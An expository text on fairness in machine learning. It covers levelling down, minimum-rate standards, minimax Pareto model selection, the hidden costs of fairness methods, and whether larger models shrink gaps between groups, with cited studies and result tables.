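An audit needs fresh questions because a developer who tries many versions and keeps the best one will usually see an improvement even if no version is actually better. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured this effect for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If all 36 had been no better than the original prompt, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

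Worst-group accuracy can also understate a gain. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy on German fell slightly, so German became the worst language and worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. An audit should therefore report both the new worst-group accuracy and the change for the group that was originally worst.

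Dividing the same test into more groups makes improvements harder to detect. On MultiNLI, 17 of 22 prompts gave significant gains on the whole test, but when Marchenko and Somov split the same answers into ten random groups, no prompt gave a significant gain on the worst group. Four prompts did significantly help the originally worst group on Gemma 3 12B, the model used to find them. None of these gains held on two other models, and in three of the eight prompt-model pairs the prompt did significant harm. A developer who changes the underlying model should repeat the audit.

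### The levelling-down objection

In the CelebA example, some people benefit from the change. Levelling down, by contrast, makes performance more equal only by worsening it where it was good. In the earlier example of unequal noise, it raised the error on easy inputs from 1% to 20%, matching the error on hard ones, and helped nobody.

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, used such cases to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, the change to 20% everywhere is an improvement in at least one respect, because it removes an inequality. Parfit and many others find this unacceptable.

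Most egalitarians reply that they value how well off people are as well as equality, so they can hold that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory must be right about which facts make an outcome better, as well as about which outcomes are better overall, and that it is implausible that an outcome is better in any way when it is better for no one. A bolder reply is that an outcome can be better even if it is better for no one. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

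Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to rules that require equal error rates. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it detects 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. Changing its least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk" raises detection to 70% but causes some false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the only remaining way to equalize the rates is to lower detection for white patients to 70%. The system would then miss 100 more cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, without helping any Black patients.

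Reversing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so ordinary methods can equalize two groups' detection rates with the least loss of accuracy by reversing uncertain predictions in both groups, which raises one rate and lowers the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, raised rates for one group and lowered them for the other. Researchers often report only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

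Equality can still have good effects that justify a loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly withhold a model that works well only for the majority, to pressure a company to fix it. Equality also matters more when people compete for something scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) discusses cases where limited resources force a loss on one group, as when a hospital can't offer fast-track treatment to everyone. Correct diagnoses aren't scarce in this way, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning.

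### Image classifiers that got worse for every group

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested how often fairness methods level down in practice. They trained classifiers to recognize 13 attributes, such as glasses and hats, in CelebA photographs, and compared performance on photographs labeled male with performance on the rest. Of the photographs that have an attribute, the detection rate is the share in which the model finds it. The table shows average results for five methods, each compared with its own ordinary model.

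| Method | Gap in detection rate, points | Detection rate, best group | Detection rate, worst group | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting examples | 15.2 → 7.7 | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| Domain-independent training | 15.2 → 9.6 | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 89.5% → 88.9% |
| Debiasing with generated images | 12.5 → 9.1 | 73.9% → 70.4% | 61.3% → 61.3% | 90.1% → 89.9% |
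| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 90.1% → 87.9% |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 91.4% → 86.4% |

All five methods narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy in both the best and the worst group. FairMixup and the penalty left the smallest gaps, but they also found far fewer attributes in both groups. FairMixup increased the number of missed attributes in the worst group from 271 to 557 per 1,000. The first two methods found more attributes in the worst group, though with enough false alarms to lower its accuracy.

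Zietlow and colleagues trace this to the same problem that limits group DRO without regularization. A large network fits nearly all its training images, so a fairness rule applied to them has nothing to rebalance, and the gap appears only on new images. A method can still narrow the gap by making the model worse overall. For example, a model that never detects anything has a detection rate of zero in every group.

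Zietlow and colleagues' own method generates new training images by blending similar ones. It raised worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4% but widened the detection gap from 12.5 to 14.3 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected it. The trade-off returned when they used four groups, defined by both gender and the correct answer, with worst-group accuracy rising from 61.7% to 68.1% and average accuracy falling from 87.4% to 85.8%. They recommend judging models by the worst group's error instead of the gap, and collecting more data from that group.

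### Minimum standards and priority

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In the screening example, a minimum detection rate of 70% requires better detection for Black patients but gives no reason to lower detection for white patients. This is an error limit on missed cancers. On a census dataset, they raised the rate of favorable predictions for women to match the rate for men without lowering the men's rate. This reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary equalization does, because it required reversing predictions that were more certain.

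The minimum has to apply to each group separately. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule can still level down if it requires the same share of each group to reach a minimum, because lowering the share in every group can satisfy it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down.

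Under Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In the earlier calculation, this means giving errors in the hard region a weight r above 1. Someone who accepts the first CelebA exchange must set r at 8.5 or more. However high r is, an extra error on an easy input never counts as an improvement.

### Minimax Pareto selection

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, give the worst group absolute priority but forbid needless harm to the others. Their rule has two steps:

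1. Discard a model if another available model is at least as good in every group and better in at least one.
2. Among the remaining models, choose the one with the lowest worst-group error.

The first step discards a model with 20% error on both easy and hard inputs if one with 1% and 20% is available. The models that remain are called Pareto optimal. The second step may not select the model with the smallest gap. Suppose model X has errors of 5%, 15% and 20% in three groups, and model Y has 12%, 13% and 22%. Both remain after the first step because each has a lower error than the other in at least one group. The rule then selects X, even though Y has the smaller gap.

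To find such a model, Martinez and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the groups' losses:

μ₁r₁(h) + μ₂r₂(h) + … + μ_m r_m(h), with every weight above zero

Here r₁(h) is the loss of model h in group 1. A model with the lowest possible sum must be Pareto optimal, because any model better in one group and no worse in the others would have a lower sum. The algorithm trains a model, raises the weights of groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss found so far, and trains again.

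They tested this on hospital records, predicting which intensive-care patients would die. They used eight groups based on age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
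| Minimax Pareto, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

The minimax Pareto model made 1,330 more errors per 10,000 patients than the average-case model. Since the average-case model performed especially badly on patients who died, many of the added errors are probably false alarms about survivors, which may be a reasonable tradeoff for identifying patients in danger. The last row is harder to defend, because equalizing the results further added another 380 errors per 10,000 without helping the worst group. Martinez and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

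The rule forbids only needless harm and sets no limit on harm that helps the worst group. It would allow a thousand more errors elsewhere to avoid one among blond men, if no available model achieved the same with fewer. A developer who finds this excessive can add a limit on the average error or use a finite r.

Comparing groups by their raw losses can also be misleading when some are easier to predict. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

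(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. In an experiment that predicted the incomes of North Dakota workers from age, the loss could be reduced about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the worst regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline and white workers −74%, so the model was worse for white workers than guessing the average. Maximizing the smaller percentage gave both groups 57%. This second method guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, but a group may still do worse than it did under the previous model.

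### Costs that accuracy tables omit

**Labels.** Group DRO uses group labels for both training and tuning, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes. Labeling CelebA's 162,770 training images at ten seconds each would take about 450 hours. Finding 100 blond men for a validation set would mean labeling about 11,700 randomly chosen photographs. Some methods, including the equalization step in the last row of the hospital table, also need a person's group label for every prediction. Using that label may be unacceptable when the group is ethnicity, and the label is unavailable when the group depends on whether the patient will survive.

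**Tuning and computation.** A group DRO training run takes at most about 5% longer than an ordinary one, but trying 50 combinations of settings takes 50 runs. Minimax Pareto training needs a new round of training each time the weights change, and adversarial training for images takes about nine times as much computation per update. In a fair comparison, the ordinary model gets the same budget, which could be used for more tuning, more data or a larger network.

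A system that can abstain can meet an error limit by answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues gave each difficulty level its own threshold, Qwen3-4B answered about 3,700 fewer questions per 10,000. About 3,200 of those answers would have been right and 500 wrong, so the model lost more than six correct answers for each error it avoided. An audit should count refusals separately in each region, since the people the change was meant to help may receive most of them.

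Accuracy also may not reflect changes in a model's probabilities. In Boero and colleagues' test of clipped multipliers, for example, loss on the common source rose by 41%.

### Whether larger models shrink the trade-off

Larger models are usually more accurate even in the worst region, but the gap between regions often remains. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models on Dollar Street, a set of photographs from homes at different income levels. With the largest training dataset, the smallest model's accuracy was 32.0% for the poorest homes and 61.0% for the richest. The largest model's was 34.1% and 66.1%, so the gap grew from 29 to 32 points. More varied training data narrowed the gap for the smallest model but not consistently for the larger ones.

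*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in four families of models that process images and text. Average and worst-group accuracy generally rose with size. But in the LLaVA family, average accuracy rose from 68% to 71% while the gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

Increasing model size seems to help least when a shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) used pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object usually indicate the type of car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both clues were right and only 0.16 when both were misleading. The amount of training data was correlated with accuracy in every group of pictures.

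Larger models even do worse than smaller ones on some kinds of question. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. They found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse on a category of question than a smaller model from the same family. With so many comparisons, some of these cases will be due to chance, but 13 categories showed the pattern in more than one family.

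Better information may reduce the trade-off between worst-group and average performance more directly. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025), models that used each image's location had the best worst-group performance on every dataset.

Even if the gap stays the same, a larger model might be able to lower the worst group's error while adding fewer errors elsewhere. The closest evidence is the earlier CelebA comparison from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, where the large model had lower worst-group error at nearly the same average error. But the two models also differed in their training method. A proper test would require training models of several sizes with and without protection for the worst group, then comparing how many errors the protection adds elsewhere for each error it removes from that group.
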